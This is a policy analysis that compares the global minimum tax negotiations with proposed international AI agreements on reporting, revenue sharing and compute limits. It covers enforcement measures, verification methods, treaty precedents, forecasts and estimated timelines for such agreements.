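| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues, as a ban; Trager and colleagues | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU law; PauseAI; Al Ramiah and colleagues, as an example | 4 months |
| 10²⁶ | California law | 3 years |

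Governments would have to keep changing any compute threshold as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil propose that members meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it, and other researchers propose revising thresholds every couple of months. Tax officials have not had to keep changing their 750 million euro threshold. If every change to a compute threshold needed unanimous consent, each revision would give holdouts another chance to bargain.

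### Who could hold out

According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent. An agreement without the United States would therefore cover at most about 25 percent of that computing power. An agreement without China could cover about 85 percent, and one between only the United States and China would cover about 90 percent.

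By those figures, the United States is even harder to replace than it was in the tax negotiations. Its share of large-scale compute is 50% larger than the share of points that gave it a veto over Pillar One. China's share is much smaller, but American officials would be unlikely to accept limits that didn't also bind their main rival, so in practice China has a veto too.

The threshold determines whether any other country could hold out. A country with a thousand chips would need years for one training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the other countries could probably ignore it. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take it only 12 days. A thousand H100s cost about 31 million dollars at 2025 prices, which dozens of governments and many companies could afford. A limit that low would turn many countries that hardly matter today into possible holdouts.

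Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too and nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two governments could therefore start an agreement without waiting for 147 others, but they would have to bring in the rest before long.

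Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines can also hold out, even if they have few supercomputers. The Netherlands has a small share of the world's AI compute, but the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines is based there. If the Dutch government let the company keep selling them to everyone, an agreement to restrict chip production would fail.

### Refusing chips to outsiders

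A compute agreement would need a version of the tax backstop to put pressure on any country that let developers train whatever models they liked. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven", after tax havens, and would respond by cutting off its chip supply.

This has a good chance of working against a country that imports all its chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, all of them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, so a few governments could enforce the rule. The controls would affect very little other trade, because fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are state-of-the-art AI chips. A country could stockpile chips before the rule took effect, but they would soon be out of date. Belfield expects resentment from large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates if they have no approved regulation, but they would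 have few alternatives.

The threat to withhold chips is weaker against China, because the United States has already carried it out. Belfield replies that the agreement would at least let China regain access by accepting inspections. That offer loses value as China's own chips improve. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, but the small number of H200 orders suggests that Beijing would rather wait for Chinese chips than depend on American licences.

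Refusing to supply chips would not restrain the United States, which designs most of them. Its allies could in theory stop supplying chipmaking machines and finished chips, but they rely on American technology and military protection, so an embargo isn't a serious threat. The tax backstop was a stronger threat because its rules covered American companies, and it still failed when the United States threatened to retaliate.

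### Conditions on cloud providers

A developer that can't buy chips may rent them, so governments could require cloud companies to check who their customers are and refuse large jobs from countries outside the agreement. Legally, this is close to the tax backstop, because each government would regulate companies on its own territory to influence what happens elsewhere. The November export restrictions already do something similar by covering chips in foreign data centres.

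An advantage of rented compute over exported chips is that the supplier can cut it off at any time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such access control as usable today, since cloud companies already suspend customers who break their terms. Their billing records also show how much compute each customer uses.

Customers can get around these checks by splitting their work. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations and a developer divides a training run equally among five providers. Each sees 2 × 10²³, well below the limit. To notice, the providers would have to pool their figures and know that five differently named customers belonged to the same owner. Tax authorities face the same difficulty with corporate groups that split themselves up to stay below a threshold, but they can require consolidated accounts, and there is no equivalent for a group's compute.

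Cloud companies could also try to recognise training from the way a job uses chips, power and networks. Ansari cites software that did this with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software were wrong 5 percent of the time in each direction, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 jobs that were not training.

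Cloud rules also don't cover anyone with their own data centre. They are therefore more useful against a small country or a start-up that has to rent computing power than against the large American and Chinese developers that matter most. A country outside the agreement with spare chips could also attract the customers that other countries turned away.

### Closing markets to uncertified countries

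Trager and colleagues suggested a third kind of pressure in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, that met its standards for overseeing AI. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

The advantage is that any country with customers could take part, including those that make no chips. A country with a large market can change foreign companies' behaviour this way, as the United States did with foreign banks through FATCA. Developers that had invested heavily in a model would not want to lose the European or Japanese market, and might press their own government to seek certification.

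A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would be very hard to enforce. Customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used a particular model to design a car, and anyone can copy a freely downloadable model across a border. A narrower ban on selling AI services from uncertified countries would be more practical. The EU already applies a similar rule to individual developers, who must meet the AI Act's requirements to sell their models there.

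The ban would also hurt the countries that imposed it. If the United States stayed uncertified, European companies would lose access to most of the leading models while their competitors kept using them. It would probably retaliate, as it did over digital taxes. So a ban seems more promising against a small holdout whose AI services have good substitutes.

### Why a compute limit is harder to enforce than a tax

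All three measures cost money to use, whereas the tax backstop raises revenue for a government that uses it against a foreign group. Suppose a country outside the agreement wants to buy 100,000 chips at 31,000 dollars each. A government that blocks the sale costs its own industry 3.1 billion dollars in revenue. If it would otherwise have taken 25 percent of that revenue, as the United States plans to do with H200 sales to China, it also gives up about 780 million dollars.

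The two systems also give members different incentives when others stop enforcing them. Suppose three countries share a 10 million euro top-up tax equally. If two of them drop out, the third collects all 10 million, so it has more reason to continue. Now suppose three countries each sell a billion dollars of similar chips to an outsider and agree to stop. If two of them start selling again, the outsider gets its chips while the third still gives up its billion dollars in sales, so each member has less reason to comply as more of the others cheat.

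This second example depends on buyers being able to replace one country's products with another's. For the most advanced chips they often can't, and one supplier's refusal to sell could be enough to stop the training, so compute controls are less fragile than controls on an ordinary product would be. They would become more fragile if China or anyone else developed a full supply chain, because suppliers that refused to sell would then lose sales without stopping the training.

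A government that thinks a training run could cause a catastrophe should be willing to lose a few billion dollars to prevent it. Belfield expects suppliers to keep cooperating because they share such fears and want to protect developers at home from unregulated competition. But every other country would also be protected from the catastrophe without paying anything. Governments also disagree about the danger, while in the tax case they could all agree on the value of 10 million euros.

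The domestic top-up tax also rewarded low-tax countries for joining, but a country that limits its own data centres gets no such reward. Governments could create one by charging for large training runs instead of banning them, and letting the host country collect the charge first. That would copy the tax design quite closely, but a rich enough developer could then buy permission, and a finance ministry that earned billions from training runs would be a poor judge of whether to stop them.

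Access to chips is probably the better reward. Under Belfield's plan, a country that accepts inspections can buy advanced chips, and one that refuses can't. For most countries, that access would be worth more than any tax revenue from AI they could hope for soon. But the agreement would then depend on the few governments that control the supply, above all the United States, being willing to keep selling to countries that qualify. After the last few years of changes to American export rules, other governments might want a firmer promise than an American licence.

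### What inspectors and hardware can check

The minimum tax relies mostly on accounts that companies prepare and national authorities audit. In a compute agreement, the United States and China would want stronger evidence from each other, since a hidden training run might give one of them a military advantage. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of checking or controlling AI hardware and rated how close each was to use as of April 2026. The table lists some of the most relevant.

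| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Usable now | Miss private data centres |
| Power use | Usable now for finding large sites | Can't separate AI training from other heavy computing |
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Needs many inspectors and gives no continuous view |
| Chip registry | Needs engineering | Depends on manufacturers and buyers reporting every transfer |
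| Location checks by signal delay | Needs engineering | A determined state might learn to fake them |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Replaying parts of a training run | Needs research | The methods are still immature |
| Chips that need several governments' approval to train | Speculative | No prototype or agreed way to manage the keys |

Location checks use the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves less, since the network may be busy. Researchers whom Ansari cites think a few dozen servers would be enough for a worldwide system and would cost less than a million dollars over several years. The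 checks would help catch smuggling, but they can't detect forbidden work on a chip that is where it should be.

A developer could let inspectors check a training run by saving copies of the model at intervals. An inspector would choose two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them on a computer both sides trusted, and see whether the first copy turned into the second. This could confirm that the run happened as declared. It would not reveal a second run on undeclared chips, so inspectors would still need a reliable count of the chips.

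Meters inside chips would measure the total directly. In one design, each chip can perform a set number of operations, then stops unless the authorities renew its allowance. The extra circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Nvidia's chips already contain operation counters, but engineers built them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure versions, according to estimates that Ansari reports. Replacing enough of the old chips would take another four years. If governments began now, the system would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034.

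The delay is a problem because these methods work best while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and Ansari expects that period to last about as long as the methods would take to develop. Training methods are also changing. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on chips spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. If that works for much larger models, a developer could avoid building the huge sites that satellites and power meters can detect.

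Even if training compute could be measured perfectly, a limit on it would leave loopholes. A company could stay below the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a larger one, or by building on a model that someone else had already trained. It could also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which doesn't count as training. Negotiators would have to decide which of these uses to include, and each one they added would mean more for inspectors to check and more that companies could dispute.

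An agreement in the next few years would therefore depend mainly on inspectors, company records and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues accept this and would give inspectors continuous physical access to chips until better hardware existed. The technology for this is ready, but both countries would have to let foreign officials into their most valuable data centres. Ansari argues that checks only need to produce evidence of cheating in time for other governments to respond, even if they don't make cheating impossible. This standard is easier to meet, but only if those governments have already decided what they would do.

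## Whether the comparison holds

Anyone who uses the minimum tax to predict how fast governments could agree on AI relies on five premises:

1. Both problems are races in which countries undercut one another.
2. A country gains by joining the agreement.
3. Governments can check compliance through companies' records.
4. The same few states decide whether there is a deal.
5. The two problems are about equally urgent.

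The verdicts below are inferences, though much of the evidence comes from research on AI and arms control.

### Racing for investment and racing for power

Governments that regulate AI face a version of tax competition. A country that demands safety tests can lose a data centre to its neighbour, just as a country with high taxes can lose a factory. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) expects companies to look for more permissive jurisdictions. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, describes how the British government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment.

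But AI, unlike tax, is also a matter of security. A country that loses investment to a tax haven can cut its own rate next year and win some back. Governments fear that whoever loses the race to build the most powerful AI will have no second chance, and that fear changes how they respond to danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which a disaster would hurt both sides equally, and finds that the size of the disaster does not deter either side.

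Suppose, as a simplified example, that two countries are close to deploying a system that has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever deploys it. If all goes well, the first to deploy gains 100 and the other gains nothing. In a catastrophe, both lose 1,000. On average, going first is worth 80 minus 200, or −120, and letting the rival go first is worth −200. Each country therefore prefers to go first, by a margin of 80, although both would be better off if neither did. If each lost 10,000 in a catastrophe instead, the two values would be −1,920 and −2,000, and the margin would still be 80.

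This result depends on the rival deploying no matter what. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which countries choose beforehand whether to race, and restraint is stable if the expected harm is larger than the advantage of going first. In the example, a country that could count on its rival to hold back would get 0 by also holding back and −120 by deploying. So an AI agreement would have to convince each side that the other had stopped. The minimum tax required less trust, because a government that doubted its neighbours could collect the top-up itself.

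Tan also finds that sharing the prize can remove the reason to race. If the winner in the example had to give the loser half of its 100, going first would bring no advantage. A revenue-sharing agreement could therefore make AI safer, which was never a purpose of Pillar One. But sharing revenue would not reassure a government that fears military defeat, because money can't make up for that.

The premise holds for countries competing to host AI companies. It is mostly wrong about the United States and China.

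### Whether countries gain by joining

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the better precedent. Its members agreed to use less of something valuable, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. They also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty so that producers could not relocate there, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. This put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage without raising any revenue. A plan to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections would work in much the same way.

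Poor countries needed more persuading. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls an Indian diplomat's early response in his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*: "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." In 1990 the members created a fund to help developing countries phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and nearly every country eventually joined the protocol.

CFCs turned out to be replaceable. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (Grevsmühl and Briday, 2023) notes that the United States had banned non-essential CFC aerosols by 1977, so its industry had already developed some alternatives. AI developers have no comparable substitute for compute. They can use better algorithms, but the strictest proposals would also restrict algorithm research.

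Most countries import their advanced chips and would probably gain by joining an agreement, but Wilkinson and colleagues see no incentive for the United States to constrain its AI companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. As with the minimum tax, the premise therefore holds for most countries but not for the one whose participation matters most.

### What company records can and cannot show

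Cloud companies could report on AI developers much as banks report on their customers. Other industries have similar duties. Heim and colleagues point out that airlines must verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

Unlike a tax, a limit on AI may have to work almost perfectly. If tax authorities collect 95 percent of what companies owe, they lose 5 percent of the revenue. But if developers attempt 20 forbidden training runs and inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching each one, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and one may be enough to do great harm. Late detection is also harder to remedy, because a tax authority can still collect an underpayment with interest three years later, while a forbidden model may by then have been copied all over the world.

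This objection is easy to overstate. A run slightly above the limit might do no harm, and a very large one takes long enough to give inspectors several chances to find it. If a run lasts four months and inspectors have an even chance of finding it each month, they will find it before it ends 94 percent of the time. But that assumes the monthly chances are independent, and inspectors who don't know that the building exists will probably miss the run every month.

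A harder problem is that the government itself may cheat. Tax officials usually want to find money that companies have hidden from them, but a government in an AI race might help its developers hide a training run. Its rivals would therefore want to see the evidence themselves. But according to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential models and training processes.

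Company records are probably good enough for agreements on reporting, but a compute limit between rivals would also need inspectors, intelligence gathering or secure hardware.

### Two decisive states instead of dozens

The United States would be decisive in a compute agreement, as it was in the tax talks. The tax went ahead without China, but a compute agreement would need China's participation. Most of the small countries that complicated the tax talks would matter much less.

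Having only two parties could make a compute deal faster, because two governments can meet in private and trade concessions without having to win over a holdout such as Estonia. But it does not guarantee speed. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in June 1982 and signed it in July 1991. They had to agree on how to count and inspect each other's weapons.

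The balance between the two sides also matters. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a comparison by Boudreaux and colleagues of two attempts to control nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan of 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. China might see a compute limit the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, because its best models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites this estimate from Epoch AI.

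Companies have more influence over AI than they had over the tax. Chesterman stresses that a small number of them decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. Regulators also depend on these companies for knowledge. Britain gave its AI safety institute 100 million pounds for its first two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than a major developer spends in a week. Governments still control markets, power supplies and export licences, so they could impose an agreement that companies disliked. But they would struggle to write a good one without the companies' help.

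The premise is therefore wrong about who decides. Two decisive states might agree faster than dozens would, depending mainly on how much they would need to inspect.

### How much a delay costs

Tax negotiators had deadlines, including the threat of American tariffs. Still, a year's delay mostly cost governments a year's revenue, and the same rules would have worked just as well a year later. AI, however, could change so much during a negotiation that the finished rules would be out of date.

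Countries that leave a treaty usually have to give notice so that the others can prepare. Finke recommends only four months' notice for an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. With a longer notice period, members might still be bound by the limit while an outsider overtook them. The minimum tax took 56 months to get from a mandate to binding law, about fourteen times as long as building that data centre.

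Governments might move faster if they felt greater urgency. In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues described AI as a peripheral concern for decision-makers and expected that to change within two years. The American and Chinese presidents have since discussed AI twice, without agreeing to limit anything. The premise of the comparison fails because AI is more urgent than tax. Even if the tax case correctly predicted how long an AI negotiation would take, the agreement might come too late to be useful.

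### How long other agreements took

The table compares the minimum tax with five other agreements. It counts months from the first formal mandate or the start of detailed talks, rounding up any partial month.

| Agreement | Start | Signed or agreed | In force | Months to agree | Further months to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-money-laundering task force (FATF) | July 1989 | 1990 | No treaty | Under 12 | Varies by country |
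| Montreal Protocol | May 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 28 | 16 |
| Minimum tax | May 2019 | October 2021 | January 2024 | 29 | 27 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 35 | 21 |
| START | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 110 | 41 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 150 | 52 |

Several of the starting dates are debatable. The mandate for the Montreal Protocol is in the UN environment programme's official record, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UNEP, 1987), but Benedick dates the negotiations from late 1986, which would mean they took less than a year. Counting from 1974, when two chemists first warned about CFCs, would give thirteen years. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts twelve years for negotiating the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, while a British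 foreign ministry blog (FCDO, 2022) gives about twenty, starting from 1972. The table dates the NPT from the first American draft, but Ireland had proposed such a treaty in 1958.

The minimum tax looks typical of the faster group. It took about as long to agree as the Montreal Protocol and six months less than the NPT. It was slower to take effect than either, partly because of the disputes inside the EU.

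### What the fast agreements had in common

The faster agreements started with a lot of work already done. Before the Montreal talks, about 150 scientists from several countries had produced a joint assessment of the ozone layer, nearly 1,100 pages long. NPT negotiators could rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check compliance, since it was already inspecting nuclear sites. The tax negotiators had the Inclusive Framework and their blueprints.

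In each case, the strongest countries also wanted the agreement and could accept its terms. The G7 itself set up FATF at its Paris summit in July 1989, out of concern about the drug trade, according to *International Legal Sources III*. The NPT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their nuclear weapons while most other members promised not to build any. The United States supported CFC controls because it had already restricted some uses at home.

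Some of the agreements were also modest at first. The Montreal Protocol froze the use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20 percent from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. Members later agreed to phase them out and expanded the list from 8 chemicals to more than 90. FATF began with 16 members and 40 recommendations that nobody had to ratify. It later added a blacklist. Banks respond by moving business away from the listed countries, according to a page hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university. Businesses in those countries then press their governments to comply.

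START and the Chemical Weapons Convention required much more of their members, who had to destroy weapons they already owned and let foreign inspectors into secret sites. The inspections seem to have added a lot of time to the negotiations. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of verification, opened for signature in 1972 after a fairly short negotiation. Russian president Boris Yeltsin later admitted that Moscow had violated it.

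Ratification was slow too. The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect only after 65 countries had ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Three Decades of Chemical Weapons Elimination*. START took more than three years to take effect, mainly because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it and left strategic nuclear weapons in four new countries.

Finke thinks START is perhaps the closest parallel to a compute limit. If so, the tax case is a poor guide to how long it would take to agree on such a limit. It is a better guide to agreements on AI reporting and revenue sharing, where governments would also be dealing with companies' records and money.

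### Does it take a crisis?

Many researchers expect governments to do little about AI until something goes badly wrong. Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, citing the founding of the United Nations after the Second World War. Wilkinson and colleagues think an AI disaster could briefly allow action that now seems impossible, because leaders would have to decide quickly and opponents would find it harder to block them.

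The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident supports them. The reactor exploded in April 1986. By September governments had adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries about an accident and one on helping them, and the first took effect in October. That is faster than any treaty in the table. But the conventions did not set rules for running a reactor safely. Governments adopted a treaty on that only in 1994, eight years after the accident.

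FATF also moved quickly after a shock. It issued recommendations on terrorist financing in October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, according to *FATF Publications*, a page from the US Treasury's FinCEN. FATF was twelve years old by then and could add to its existing rules. The chemical weapons talks gained less from a crisis. *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* describes how Iraq's use of the weapons against Iran sped up the talks, but negotiators did not finish the text until four years after that war ended.

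The Montreal Protocol is the main evidence on the other side. Benedick calls it preventive action rather than a response to harm. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the regions where most people live. In 1985 British scientists had reported an ozone hole over Antarctica, but most scientists thought it might be an anomaly, and the negotiators agreed to leave it out of the talks.

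Grevsmühl and Briday doubt that the negotiators could ignore the ozone hole. NASA's brightly coloured satellite maps of it appeared in newspapers, on television, in Senate hearings and in presentations to diplomats. Robert Watson, who led the international assessment, later said the images had affected the negotiators, especially the Europeans, who had been the main opponents of controls. So governments may have needed some alarm to act, but not a disaster. The minimum tax did not follow a single disaster either, although the pandemic and the threat of a trade war both helped.

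Other crises produced little agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning, and they accept that many crises change nothing. Anyone who looks for the cause of a successful treaty will nearly always find some alarming event in the years before it. A fair test would also count the alarming events that led to no treaty, and nobody seems to have done this for technology agreements. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists what makes a warning lead to effective change as a research question.

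Tan predicts that smaller AI disasters would not stop the race. In the earlier example, suppose an accident convinced both countries that the chance of catastrophe was 40 percent instead of 20. Going first would be worth −340 and letting the rival go first −400, so each would still prefer to go first. An accident would help only if it persuaded them to negotiate and gave each a reason to believe the other would stop. It could just as easily make them less willing to negotiate and less trusting if each government blamed the other's developers.

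A crisis therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast agreement. It helps most when governments already have a draft and an institution to run it. Chatham House suggests drafting treaties in advance and leaving enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the treaties. That would save some time, but those are the hardest questions, and governments may not answer them well in an emergency. Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan if the first serious one could be irreversible.

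### Choosing a precedent

There are so many agreements to choose from that almost anyone can find one to support the answer they want. A campaigner for an AI treaty can make a defensible case that the Montreal Protocol took less than a year, and an opponent can make one that the Chemical Weapons Convention took twenty years.

Negotiation times vary widely even among treaties that limit military hardware. Five powers agreed on the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 at a conference that lasted less than three months, though it capped the size of warships and their guns, including ships not yet built. The United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years to negotiate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and nine to negotiate START. Battleships are hard to hide, and governments could check most of what the 1972 treaty covered by satellite, but START required inspectors on the ground.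 A compute limit would probably be quicker to negotiate if governments could check it from outside data centres, but most of the information they want is only available inside.

The table is also a biased sample because it includes only treaties that succeeded. It leaves out the Baruch Plan, which failed, and Pillar One, which has a finished text but no members. Its average therefore estimates how long an agreement takes if it happens, not how long a government should expect to wait for one.

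Hatz defends comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons even though the technologies differ greatly. Researchers use them to find concepts, learn from failures and take ambitious ideas seriously. These uses don't require a close match, but predicting a date does. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies, recommends asking which functions AI governance needs instead of which existing institution it most resembles. To predict timing, a forecaster could likewise write down what an agreement must do, such as restrain the strongest states or place inspectors on a rival's territory, before looking up how long similar agreements took. A compute limit between the United States and China would have to do both, which makes START the closer comparison even if the forecaster would prefer to use Montreal.

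## Estimated timelines and the ways agreements could fail

Suppose governments told officials in January 2027 to negotiate an AI agreement, and each stage then took as long as it did for the minimum tax. Negotiators would reach a political deal after 29 months, in June 2029. The first laws would take effect 27 months later, in September 2031, and companies would file their first reports after another 30 months, in March 2034.

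These dates rest on several assumptions. Nobody has given such a mandate yet, and each month of delay makes all three dates a month later. The calculation also assumes that countries can adopt the rules through national laws and that the negotiation succeeds, though Pillar One started from the same mandate as the minimum tax and has raised no money. Finally, it assumes that AI negotiators would begin with as much already in place as tax officials had in 2019. If they begin where tax officials were in 2013, the dates would be much later.

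| Milestone | Tax intervals from the 2019 mandate | Tax intervals from the 2013 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Political deal | June 2029 | April 2035 |
| First laws | September 2031 | July 2037 |
| First reports | March 2034 | January 2040 |

### Ranges for the three kinds of agreement

Some AI agreements have closer precedents than the minimum tax as a whole, and the next table uses those precedents. The ranges are inferred from very few cases, and they all assume a mandate in January 2027 and an agreement that eventually succeeds. Numbers in brackets are stage lengths in months.

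| Agreement | Case | Political deal | Binding rules | First reports, payments or full inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reporting | Fast | January 2028 (12) | July 2029 (18) | January 2030 (6) |
| | Middle | January 2029 (24) | January 2031 (24) | July 2032 (18) |
| | Slow | January 2030 (36) | July 2032 (30) | January 2035 (30) |
| Revenue sharing | Fast | January 2029 (24) | January 2031 (24) | January 2032 (12) |
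| | Middle | January 2030 (36) | July 2033 (42) | January 2035 (18) |
| | Slow | April 2035 (99) | July 2037 (27) | January 2040 (30) |
| Compute | Fast | July 2027 (6) | January 2028 (6) | July 2028 (6) |
| | Middle | January 2032 (60) | July 2034 (30) | July 2035 (12) |
| | Slow | March 2036 (110) | August 2039 (41) | August 2040 (12) |

The fast case for reporting covers little more than serious incidents, which the EU, California and New York already require developers to report. Negotiators could reuse those definitions, and regulators could exchange reports without waiting for an accounting year to end. The middle case allows three and a half years between the deal and the first exchange, about as long as the standard for bank accounts took. The slow case allows five years, as long as FATCA and the minimum tax return took. Confidentiality is the most likely cause of delay, especially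 if the reports cover training methods.

Revenue sharing could be fairly quick if countries only coordinated taxes on local sales of AI services. No government would have to give up revenue, and many companies already collect value-added tax on digital subscriptions, so payments could start within a year of the laws passing. The middle case assumes a treaty that takes three years to draft, based on the schedule of the UN tax talks, and 42 months to ratify, based on the convention that amended many bilateral tax treaties at once. Little more than half of that convention's signatories had ratified it after three years. The slow case assumes a repeat of the minimum tax's whole history since 2013. Even that may be optimistic for a treaty that needs 67 votes in the US Senate.

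Compute has both the earliest and the latest dates in the table. Two governments could act within months if they were frightened enough, or spend a decade arguing about inspections. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* outlines the quick version. After an emergency meeting, the American president's officials would spend two to four weeks getting an initial deal with China, which would allow about three months to negotiate a better one. The fast case adds some extra time and assumes that both leaders could impose the limits under existing powers instead of waiting for a ratified treaty. No precedent supports a schedule quite like it. The closest is the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships, and those are easier to count than chips.

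The middle case for a compute agreement falls between the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took 56 months from first draft to entry into force, and START, which took 151. The slow case uses START's intervals. Both cases allow a year for a first full round of inspections.

Verification could change how long a compute agreement takes. If negotiators insisted on secure meters inside chips, they would probably have to wait until the early 2030s for the hardware. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the United States and China could instead give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. That would remove the wait for new technology, but each government would still have to let its rival's auditors see valuable secrets. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that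 working verification could let the two countries cooperate on more risks, so time spent on it early might save time later.

A dispute over relative position could also prolong the talks. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and suggests that the United States prepare to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. The threat of section 899 got a quick result from the other G7 members, but they were American allies giving up some tax revenue, while China would be giving up something it considers vital to its security.

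None of these intervals includes the wait for a mandate, though there is some pressure for one. Choussat and Khoja report that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to support international work on pacing AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad. Starting domestically might delay the mandate but shorten the later stages, since American regulators and companies would already have working procedures.

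### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts mostly concern the United States and China. In June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave a 9 percent chance that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. That forecast predates the autumn meetings between Trump and Xi, so the chance may be higher now. The forecast still suggests that the fast case for compute, a deal in July 2027, is unlikely.

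Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* covers a broader kind of treaty, one that controls or monitors AI development. Its forecasters gave a 16 percent chance that both countries would be parties by 2030 and 25 percent by 2035, though only 22 people took part. In the middle case, binding compute rules take effect in July 2034. If that is the typical date for an agreement that succeeds, about half of successful agreements would be in force by 2035, so a 25 percent forecast would imply roughly even odds of eventual success. Those odds look high for a strict compute limit, but the forecast also counts treaties that only require monitoring, which governments should find easier to accept.

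Forecasters also seem to expect some governments to sign agreements without following through. An older version of Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) put the chance that both would be parties by 2035 at 30 percent. A separate Metaculus question put the chance that both would merely sign such a treaty by then at 58 percent. Different people may have answered the two questions, but a gap that large is plausible given that many governments signed the minimum tax agreement and never put it into law.

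Foreign policy experts are pessimistic too. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal describe a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that collected 362 responses between April and June 2026. More than 80 percent of the experts expected AI governance to have little coherence in 2035. When asked what could lead to a binding multilateral agreement, they most often named a deal between the United States and China. The sample was not representative, and 84 percent of those who gave their location were in North America. *International Agreements on AI Safety* also mentions researchers who think governments can't ratify and implement AI treaties in the short to medium term, and who would rather coordinate existing institutions.

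Nobody seems to have published similar forecasts for reporting or revenue-sharing agreements.

### How much AI could change before the rules apply

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, a standard test, has fallen 13-fold a year. The first global minimum tax laws took effect 27 months after the deal. If an AI compute agreement took as long and costs kept falling at that rate, a level of performance that cost 1 million dollars to use when governments announced the agreement might cost about 3,100 dollars when the first laws took effect, a roughly 320-fold fall.

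Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. At the slower rate, the cost would fall 33-fold over 27 months.

These figures measure the price of using models, not the compute needed to train them. They matter most for rules that fix an amount of money. Suppose governments agreed on a fixed fee for a task, set at 3 percent of its price at the time. If the price fell 320-fold before the fee applied, the fee would be almost ten times the price. A fee set as a percentage of the price would avoid this problem.

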